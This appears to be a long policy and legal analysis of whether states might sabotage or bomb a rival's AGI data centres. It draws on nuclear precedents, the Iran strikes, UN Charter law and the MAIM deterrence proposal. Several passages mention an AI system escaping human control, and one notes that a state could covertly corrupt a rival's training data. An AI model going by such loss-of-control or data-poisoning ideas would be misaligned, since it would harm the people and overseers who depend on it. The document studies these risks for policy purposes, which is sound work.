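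*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions that RAND ran in 2025, in which analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, China had an AI system that could find and repair software flaws, and the United States was losing its access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it was gone. They were willing to escalate even though they had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do and could not be sure that China was behind the attacks. The sessions are weak evidence about what a real president would do, because players do not face the consequences of their choices, but the players' lack of information is realistic.

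Clark takes the RAND work to imply that experts who convince politicians that AGI will transform the world may also make those politicians more willing to attack. He expects most people to reply that politicians should be informed anyway, but says this answer is not "ironclad".

Making data centres harder to destroy could reduce the danger whatever politicians believe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, without restricting anyone's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war. Resilience would protect the leader from its rival, but if the rival became resilient too, the leader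 would lose much of its own option to strike.

### The Stokes report

In August 2026 a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published a report by Jacob Stokes that raised the possibility of bombing Chinese data centres. Stokes had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a proposal to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens", but Stokes was more cautious than that.

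In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Stokes divides the race into four periods: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, one has it, and both have it. He discusses military strikes in the middle two. If China makes a surprise breakthrough and either comes close to AGI or builds it first, he says the United States should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, finally, strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Those strikes could come before China had finished its AGI. He notes that ordinary munitions can destroy data centres, but calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to escalate. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

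He also says officials would have to decide beforehand which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war with China. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such an attack.

Stokes's formal recommendations do not include a strike. He wants the government to run an exercise that explores at what point America might act against a Chinese AGI project, and by what means. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first, though he says it has been decades since American spies were organised to gather technological secrets. His other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

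According to CNAS, Stokes makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive and only asks what would follow if it did, though Wilkins and TechRadar both write that he treats it as inevitable. He argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because its owner would have to find cost-effective uses for it. That weakens the case for bombing, since a state would be risking war to prevent an advantage that might be modest.

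In the scenario that made headlines, the United States is the "laggard state", which reverses the two countries' present positions. If falling behind justified an American attack, it would also justify a Chinese attack on American data centres today. TechRadar raises the same objection and asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that bombing data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

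The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied with *Military strikes on China's data centers*, which compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stresses that both countries are nuclear powers. It suggests that such ideas could become official policy when think-tank staff take government jobs. The article is propaganda, but this concern is reasonable, and it gives China a reason to harden its data centres even before Washington makes any decision.

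### Why America did not attack the Soviet Union or China

The United States has twice watched a hostile great power approach its first nuclear weapon without attacking it. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs. In January 1946 Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that if America were truly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

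President Truman's government never adopted the idea, partly because it could not be confident of winning quickly. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself make Moscow surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

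American intelligence also misjudged when the Soviets would have a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. A government that had relied on this estimate and planned to attack at the last moment would have been about four years too late.

Even after the first Soviet atomic test, some officials wanted to attack while the Soviet arsenal was small. Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950. They doubted that an attack would force the Soviets to accept American terms, and thought many Americans would find it morally repugnant. That September, the general who headed the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week if ordered to, and the air force suspended him.

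President Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear bomb so much that in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviets would act against China's nuclear plants or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the case for attacking China's nuclear plants. He concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political and military risks. China could rebuild within a few years, and American intelligence might not have found all the plants. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, preferring to let China test a bomb. China did so on 16 October.

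The analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and a few weeks before the test they thought China would not have enough until the following year. The bomb used enriched uranium, so a strike on the plutonium plant would have hit the wrong target. A state could make a similar mistake with AGI if its spies watched the largest data centre while the decisive work took place in a smaller one.

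When the Soviet Union and China built their first nuclear bombs, the United States was much stronger than either country and clearly understood what the bombs could do because it already had its own. It later deterred both countries. These precedents are encouraging for a world in which two states have AGI, but they support restraint less strongly if AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence, because the first Soviet and Chinese bombs could not cancel America's deterrent.

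### Attacks that did take place

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, destroying it within minutes, and Iraq never rebuilt it. The Security Council, with American support, condemned the raid, but for years many people saw it as proof that a well-aimed strike could end a weapons programme.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Using Iraqi sources, she found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, without a firm decision or a proper weapons programme. Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by starting a secret weapons programme. It had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than producing plutonium in a reactor, and Iraqi managers ran it badly. But within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

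Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed one method of building a bomb and gave Saddam a stronger motive to find another. Nobody can know whether he would have ordered a bomb anyway, as defenders of the raid argue, or whether the slower method delayed him by several years. Chinese policymakers seem to care more about using AI in factories and public services than about AGI, but an American attack could similarly persuade them to put AGI first.

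Israel's raid on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 turned out better for the attacker. North Korea had secretly helped to build the reactor, and Syria had no easy way to replace it. Israel did not admit the attack for more than ten years, which let President Assad deny that he had lost anything important. Syria cleared the site and did not retaliate. Neither side could keep an attack on a large AI data centre secret in this way, because satellite companies could photograph the ruins within a day and thousands of customers might notice that their services had stopped.

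In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. Attacks and plans for attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the country building the weapon was highly autocratic, and if the two governments' foreign policies were far apart. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they found that some attacks delayed the target's programme while others made no real difference.

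America and China fit the pattern fairly well. They fought each other in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests diverge on Taiwan and much else. But the first study covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It can help explain why a government might consider attacking, but it is little help in predicting whether that government would attack a country with hundreds of warheads.

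Iran is the most recent and largest case. Israel attacked its nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal on two enrichment plants, one of them deep inside a mountain. The first American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later said one to two years. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, which shows that an attacker can also target the people who know how to rebuild.

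Before the attack, international inspectors regularly measured Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Afterwards, Iran stopped cooperating with them and they could no longer account for it, so the attackers had to rely on their own intelligence. Like model weights, the uranium was small enough to move and valuable enough to hide.

Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale, with more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Small Wars Journal. Iran retaliated against Gulf states as well as Israel, hit Amazon's data centres and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The first campaign had done great damage, but the attackers did not trust it to keep Iran from building a bomb, and the second harmed them and their partners far more. A leading state that bombed Chinese data centres might likewise have to decide whether to attack again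 each time China rebuilt.

Two British analysts, Dolzikova and Savill (2024), warned of another danger. If Iran expected an attack on its nuclear sites, it might rush to build a weapon, and Israel might then attack sooner to prevent this. They thought the timing favoured Israel, which could strike within days or weeks, while Iran would probably need several months to a year to produce a weapon. A state developing AI could react more quickly because, although training a model takes months, copying the latest version to a hidden site might take hours.

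### Would a nuclear-armed rival believe the threat?

Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, China could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. It has around 600 warheads, and some of its missiles can reach American cities. A threat against its data centres would work only if Chinese leaders believed that an American president would run some risk of nuclear war to gain perhaps six months.

If a strike carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, it would make sense only if the months of delay were worth more than a twentieth of what the United States would lose in that war. They might be, if they gave America time to finish an AGI that settled the rivalry for good. If they only postponed the problem, America would have to strike again, and five strikes, each with a 5% risk, would together carry a 23% chance of nuclear war.

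China could also retaliate with conventional weapons. Governments often feel obliged to respond to an attack on their own territory even if it does little damage. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which stopped nearly all of them with help from its allies. According to Zoran (2024), Israel was still determined to respond because it did not want such attacks to become normal. Israel struck back within a week. A Chinese government that had just lost its most important laboratories would face much stronger pressure to retaliate.

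Some American hawks argued for attacking North Korea, and they might apply the same argument to China. Time describes their reasoning as "escalation dominance", meaning that North Korea's leader would have to limit his response in order to survive, because the United States could destroy his country completely. Critics replied that a leader who already expected to be destroyed might think he had nothing to lose. During the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro expected an American invasion and wrote to Khrushchev that if it came, that would be the moment to eliminate the danger for ever. The hawks' argument is even weaker against China, because China and the United States could each devastate the other.

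Yet states do attack nuclear powers with conventional weapons. Besides Iran's attack on Israel, India struck Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers that June. None of these attacks led to the use of nuclear weapons. But all three took place in conflicts that were already under way, and none was meant to deny the target a technology it thought its future depended on. They suggest that a limited strike on China would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, but they don't show that the risk would be small.

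A threat would be easier to believe if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, because bombing a data centre would then add less to the danger. It would also be easier to believe if the target were a site that a Chinese company rented in another country, or if the project depended on one isolated site that America could destroy in a single raid. The same would be true if American leaders were convinced that a Chinese AGI was about to disable their nuclear forces, since waiting could then seem as dangerous as attacking.

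China could make the same threat to the United States, which might believe it for the same reasons. If China's leaders thought that an American AGI would end their rule, they would accept risks that would otherwise be absurd.

The planning that Stokes recommends would make an American threat more believable, because China would see that officials had identified targets and rehearsed the decision to strike. It would also give China time to disperse its chips and copy its model weights, which would make a strike less useful. Secret planning would avoid this problem but could not deter China.

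The closest precedent is from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought over their border. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier but still had few ways to deliver one. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, and they agreed to border talks but kept building nuclear weapons.

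## Whether a strike would be lawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, so if bombing a rival's data centres would be illegal, threatening to bomb them would be too. Even hinting at an attack, as the Soviet Union did in 1969, may break international law.

The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, though China could veto any resolution against its own programme. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A leading state that planned to strike a rival's AGI project would therefore have to claim self-defence before the rival had attacked anyone.

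### How early a state may defend itself

In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use his formula to judge attacks on an enemy that has not yet struck. It requires necessity, meaning that nothing short of force would work, and imminence, meaning that the enemy is about to attack.

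Lawyers disagree about when a state may use force in self-defence. Some think it must wait until an attack has begun, while others allow it to act against an imminent one. A few would let it act against a threat that may arise later, especially a threat to its existence. Most international lawyers consider such preventive force "legally untenable", according to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose views Middle East Eye summarises.

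Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, applied these rules to China in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They concluded that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. They were writing about AI in general, but their conclusion should also hold for AGI while the rival is only training it.

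Terry Gill, a Dutch professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that a state may strike first only if it has persuasive evidence that the enemy could soon launch a serious attack, has taken concrete steps towards one and cannot be stopped any other way. The attack need not be minutes away. A strike on an AGI training run would probably fail all three tests. Nobody can be sure what an unfinished model will be able to do, and the same run could produce a commercial product. Other options remain while Washington and Beijing are still talking. The answer would change if the leader had good evidence that the rival was about to use a finished system to disable the leader's nuclear forces.

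A cyberattack might be lawful where a bomb would not. Corn and Jensen think secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to force. It could still break the rule against intervention if the attacker meant to coerce the rival over matters the rival has the right to decide for itself.

### The argument for acting early

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow action much earlier than the *Caroline* test, which requires an attack to be imminent. Article XII states that the "scale and speed" of the threat from superintelligence may require pre-emptive self-defence, and would allow it once a state is trying to develop superintelligence or "imminently intends" to try.

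The draft also makes this easy to prove, by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a model as large as GPT-5 could therefore expose its country to attack, even if it was only trying to improve a chatbot. The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

The best case for this departure rests on the purpose of the imminence rule. States can usually wait safely because they will still be able to stop or survive an attack when it comes. If a weapon could not be stopped once it existed, the last chance to act would come before it was finished. Karnavas, in *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, describes Israel's reasoning about an Iranian bomb in these terms and asks whether the law can reasonably require a state to wait for a nuclear explosion. The argument is stronger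 for a superintelligence that nobody can control. Such a system might kill everyone without any government having decided to attack, so spies would have no hostile intent to detect.

But the same argument would let any state attack any technology it feared, including a rival's biotechnology or missile defences. Gill warns that if self-defence covers attacks that might come at some unknown time, it becomes almost the same as preventive war. The attacker would also judge its own evidence, as the United States did before invading Iraq in 2003.

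During the debate over that war, a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed a different safeguard, in a passage quoted by Iranians.Global. The panel said a government with good evidence of a threat should take that evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refuses to authorise force, the panel argued, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to reconsider force later. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a veto could block authorisation even if the threat were close, and a lead of eight months might run out before the alternatives had been tried.

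Even so, the argument for acting early depends on the AGI being as dangerous to its builder as to the builder's enemies. It does not cover an AGI that the rival controls and that only makes the rival richer and stronger. States have never had a legal right to use force to stop a rival from becoming richer and stronger.

### From Osirak to Iran

The clearest ruling on preventive strikes followed Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. Twelve days after the raid, all 15 members, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from further such attacks or threats. The resolution also held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

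The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. A leading state could point out that no inspectors check Chinese AI laboratories. But China has joined no treaty that limits AI development, so it has not broken one. The resolution also affirmed every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes.

Governments have since become more tolerant of preventive attacks, but they seldom defend them openly as preventive. Few governments protested when Israel secretly bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The United States formally justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing old Council resolutions. Just Security, an American legal website, points out that Israel's letter to the Council about its June 2025 attack on Iran did not mention Article 51. The letter did, however, describe an "existential and imminent threat".

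The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel was responding lawfully to an imminent attack. Gill disagrees, because he saw no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear strike and because negotiations were still under way.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) calls the attack a manifest violation of the UN Charter, but reports that Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting "to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". On 11 March the Security Council demanded an end to Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran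 conflict 2026* (2026). An American veto made it impossible to pass any resolution against the original attack.

This response is far milder than the one in 1981, but it probably hasn't changed the law. Lawyers treat the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, one that states cannot set aside by agreement. Gill argues that a new exception would need the acceptance of nearly all states, and that silence or expressions of "understanding" do not count.

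He concedes that other states sometimes excuse illegal force. His possible examples are the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and the raid on Syria. In each case there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement, and the attacker used limited force. A single raid on an isolated AGI project might meet these conditions if talks had collapsed, but a campaign against dozens of data centres would not. China would also receive less sympathy than Iran as a target, but more support because of its trade with other countries, so many governments would hesitate to excuse an attack on it.

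### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, applies from the first strike and binds both sides, whoever started the war. An attacker may hit only military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage; otherwise it is a civilian object.

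Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 show how hard this test can be to apply. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security, explains that Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon did not by themselves make the buildings targets. Armed forces had to be using those particular sites, or almost certain to use them later. No public evidence shows that they were, and the United States normally requires contractors to keep its military data on American soil or on its bases.

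An attacker that doubts whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television claimed the Revolutionary Guards had attacked to identify how the centres supported the enemy, but the Guards needed to know that before they attacked. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, told Euronews (2026) that the site was very probably civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. The lawyers at Just Security think there is too little information for a firm verdict.

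A data centre training AGI in peacetime would be an even more doubtful target, because it contributes to no military action. The attacker would have to rely on how the rival's armed forces might use the model later, and it could not treat a possible advantage as a definite one. In wartime, a centre that runs intelligence software or trains weapons systems would clearly qualify as a target. But the lawyers say that having trained a military model does not make a centre a target by itself.

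Many data centres serve both armies and civilians. Under the prevailing view, military use can make the entire building a lawful target. The attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to the civilian parts of the building itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts it, but the United States and Israel do not.

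| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian staff killed in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Servers in the building used only by civilians | Does not count | Counts |
| Civilian data lost with those servers | Does not count | Disputed |
| Patients who die because a hospital loses its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Customers who cannot reach their bank accounts | Does not count unless physical harm follows | Does not count unless physical harm follows |

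An attacker could disable a country's banks for a week and count none of the inconvenience in the proportionality assessment. It would have to count any foreseeable hunger among people who could not pay for food. But outsiders rarely know which services a data centre hosts, so they may be unable to predict that a raid will disable a hospital.

If the rival has backups and can move its military work to another site within hours, destroying one building brings little military advantage and so justifies less civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, an attacker should use a cyberattack instead of a bomb if that would achieve the same result with less damage to civilian servers.

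The defending state must also take feasible steps to keep its military systems away from civilian ones, as South Korea does with a separate defence data centre. A government that moved its AGI project out of the commercial cloud would protect hospitals that use the same cloud, but it would also show the enemy which building to strike.

### Whether a treaty could authorise strikes

A government can lawfully invite foreign forces to act on its territory. Members of an AI treaty might similarly consent in advance to strikes on their own data centres. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 comes close to this, because it allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the members must decide together to use this power, and they have never done so.

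Article XII would let one member attack another on its own judgement. The Executive Council would review the strike afterwards, but the United States could block a finding that an American strike was unjustified. A court might decide that a government can withdraw its consent at any time, even just before a strike. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and lawyers would disagree about whether advance consent avoids such a conflict. Article XII might make a strike on a member lawful, but no leader could be sure that it would.

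A treaty could not make it lawful to strike a state that had not joined it. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them. If India stayed out, the United States and China could promise not to punish each other for bombing Indian data centres, but they could not remove India's right not to be attacked.

The draft would also keep former members open to attack. Scher and colleagues compare this to the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members, and did not authorise force. Scher and colleagues also cite precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 strikes on Iran, but the fact that states sometimes attack weapons programmes does not give them a right to do so.

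### What the law would change in practice

International law affected which allies helped the United States attack Iran in 2026, though it did not prevent the attack. Britain at first refused to let American bombers use its bases at Fairford and Diego Garcia for a pre-emptive attack, because it might break international law, according to press reports cited by Lendon. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state that lets another use its territory for aggression commits aggression itself.

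Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* reports that after Iran hit back across the region, Britain allowed the United States to use the bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles at source. Later that month, Britain extended the permission to sites from which Iran was attacking ships. If a leading state bombed Chinese data centres, allies that had refused to join the first strike might still help defend against China's response.

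Spain refused more firmly, barring the United States from using the bases at Rota and Morón and rejecting all flight plans connected with the war, even for refuelling aircraft, according to The Aviationist (2026). Fifteen American aircraft left, and Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) reports that at least seven went to Germany. The refusal inconvenienced the United States but did not seriously hinder it. President Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain.

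Bases would matter more in a strike on China. Japan hosts the most important American bases in the region, and since 1960 the United States has promised to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from them. Japan's government would have to consider both its legal position and the threat of Chinese missiles.

If the leader's strike were unlawful, the rival would gain a right of self-defence. China could then lawfully attack American forces and the bases that had launched the bombers, as long as its response was necessary and proportionate. It could not lawfully bomb civilian data centres in revenge. Dialogue Initiatives' *A War Without Rules* makes a similar distinction about Iran, whose strikes on American bases in the Gulf were arguably lawful while those on a hotel and an airport were not. But American forces use Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, usually through a secure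 Amazon cloud, according to Georgia Tech (2026), so the data centres that run it could be lawful targets in a war.

An American strike would also give other governments a justification to copy. Civil society groups cited by SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, report that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran during the 2026 war. Both sides may therefore already have treated such buildings as targets. If Washington went further and claimed a right to bomb laboratories in peacetime because of what they might build, Beijing could make the same claim against the American companies that are ahead.

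## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's project

A state might be able to stop a rival's AGI project without attacking it. If the rival expected other states to sabotage any bid for dominance, it might not make one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed a form of deterrence based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google.

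### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with superintelligence, which could follow AGI quickly if AI takes over AI research. A state that built superintelligence might use it to invent weapons that overcame every other country's nuclear forces, or might lose control of it, which could destroy everyone. Either outcome would endanger other governments, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

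The builder could not reassure its rivals with promises. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is an extreme case of the commitment problem, because nobody could punish the United States for breaking its word.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. In the original paper's example, a laboratory makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade's research would take a year. A country with an eight-month lead could do almost seven years of research, at the old pace, before its rival could start its own recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja use this argument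 to answer critics who say that two countries only months apart have little to fear from each other.

States would respond in stages, beginning with espionage to learn what the rival was building and how far it had got. Then they might try covert sabotage, perhaps with the help of insiders, so that training failed or produced a disappointing model. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for some time before anyone recognised it as an attack. If covert methods failed, a state could turn to open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, then to bombs or missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary.

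They expect the threat to work because AI projects are easy targets. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the largest data centres are so big and give off so much heat that a state could not easily bury them. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the project needs for research.

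Several measures are supposed to keep governments from attacking in a panic. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular kinds of AI development. They would build large data centres far from cities, as they did with many missile silos, so that an attack would kill few people. Inspections would help them tell whether a data centre was being used to pursue superintelligence or to run consumer services. They would also avoid protecting their projects so well that sabotage became impossible.

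A state that left its most valuable project open to attack would be accepting a vulnerability similar to the one the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, cites the treaty, which limited missile defences because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles would have had less reason to fear retaliation.

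MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a proposal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper does not separate the two. In the comments, a defender of MAIM said that states can already watch and cripple each other's largest AI projects (the prediction) and should agree to keep this possible as the technology changes (the proposal). The prediction is easier to accept than the proposal, which would require governments to turn down ordinary security improvements so that an enemy stays confident it could sabotage their AI projects.

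### A limit on the leader

Since the United States is ahead, an American project would be the most likely target. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this idea, arguing that China would notice such a large project and would not quietly accept permanent inferiority.

Wildeford and Delaney write that MAIM would leave the United States to choose between racing on, at the risk of Chinese attacks on its data centres, and negotiating a slower pace for both countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the more general point that a state in a race wants to slow only its opponent, but mutual deterrence also slows the state that makes the threats.

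The leader would give up more than the rival, because it had the better chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States would lose an opportunity to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. In return, it would be safer from a Chinese breakthrough and from an accident in a rushed project on either side. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser, winning would be worth less, so the United States would lose less by accepting the limit. But a Chinese government that agreed with Fearon would also have less reason to enforce the limit.

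The United States would have to consider other countries too. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models. An understanding between the United States and China would not satisfy Russia if it let both countries continue their projects.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

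The name MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAD deters by punishment, because an attacker would lose its cities even if its attack succeeded. MAIM deters mainly by denial, because a state's attempt to build superintelligence would fail.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
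| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its project, at least for a time |
| What the deterring state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Continuing access to the rival's project |

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by three RAND analysts, was an early critique of MAIM. One of the three, Michael Mazarr, later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

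Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI sabotage either lacks the features that support nuclear deterrence or has them only to an uncertain degree. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, early-warning systems can detect it before it arrives, and the victim knows whom to punish. The victim's surviving weapons would almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this in advance.

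Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need weapons that survive a first strike, because the sabotage comes before the rival has superintelligence to attack with. They add that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. They are right on both points, and these objections do little damage to MAIM. Tan models a race with no credible second strike and finds that fear of a later catastrophe cannot stop deployment, which is a reason to look for a threat that works earlier.

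But denial has to keep working for as long as the rival keeps trying. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they describe as "ongoing". Five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so the comparison gives little reassurance about what would happen between the United States and China.

### Where the red line would be

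For deterrence to work, the rival must know what would provoke an attack, and the deterring state must be able to detect that action in time. Its sabotage must be effective, and others must believe it would carry out the threat. It must also convince the rival that complying would keep the rival safe.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could agree on a red line. The United States could approach superintelligence through many small improvements, and China would have to decide which of them justified an attack.

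Hendrycks and Khoja respond by proposing the intelligence recursion as a specific red line, and they accept that "AGI" would be too vague. They also argue that deterrence doesn't always need a precise threshold. American officials have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Courts similarly apply imprecise standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably".

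The second answer is only partly convincing. It shows that a vague threat can deter, but an attack that shut down a power grid would be obvious, even if officials disagreed about how to respond. A laboratory could start automating research without any visible event. Courts can also settle what "reasonable" means after the fact, but no court could do this for the United States and China.

Recursion is a better threshold than AGI because it describes something a laboratory does, but it could also arrive gradually. A laboratory might let AI systems choose most experiments, write the code and judge the results while a few people approved each stage. This would not meet the strict definition of recursion, since people would still be involved, but research might already be moving several times faster. A government that wanted to stay just below the threshold would know to keep people involved.

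### Seeing progress in time

The red line only works if other states can tell when the rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to track each other's progress than those who proposed MAIM admit. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival could conceal data centres or spread training over many sites. They add that even if a project is in plain view, a foreign government may not be able to judge how dangerous its AI is.

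Barnett and Scher argue that large training runs are easy to notice, but that other states might have no warning if a laboratory could make an existing model dangerous with a little extra training.

Unreliable information would also produce false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given quarter that the rival has started a recursion, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 90% of the time but would also report one 5% of the time when there was none. Out of 1,000 such quarters, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four, even with fairly accurate agencies.

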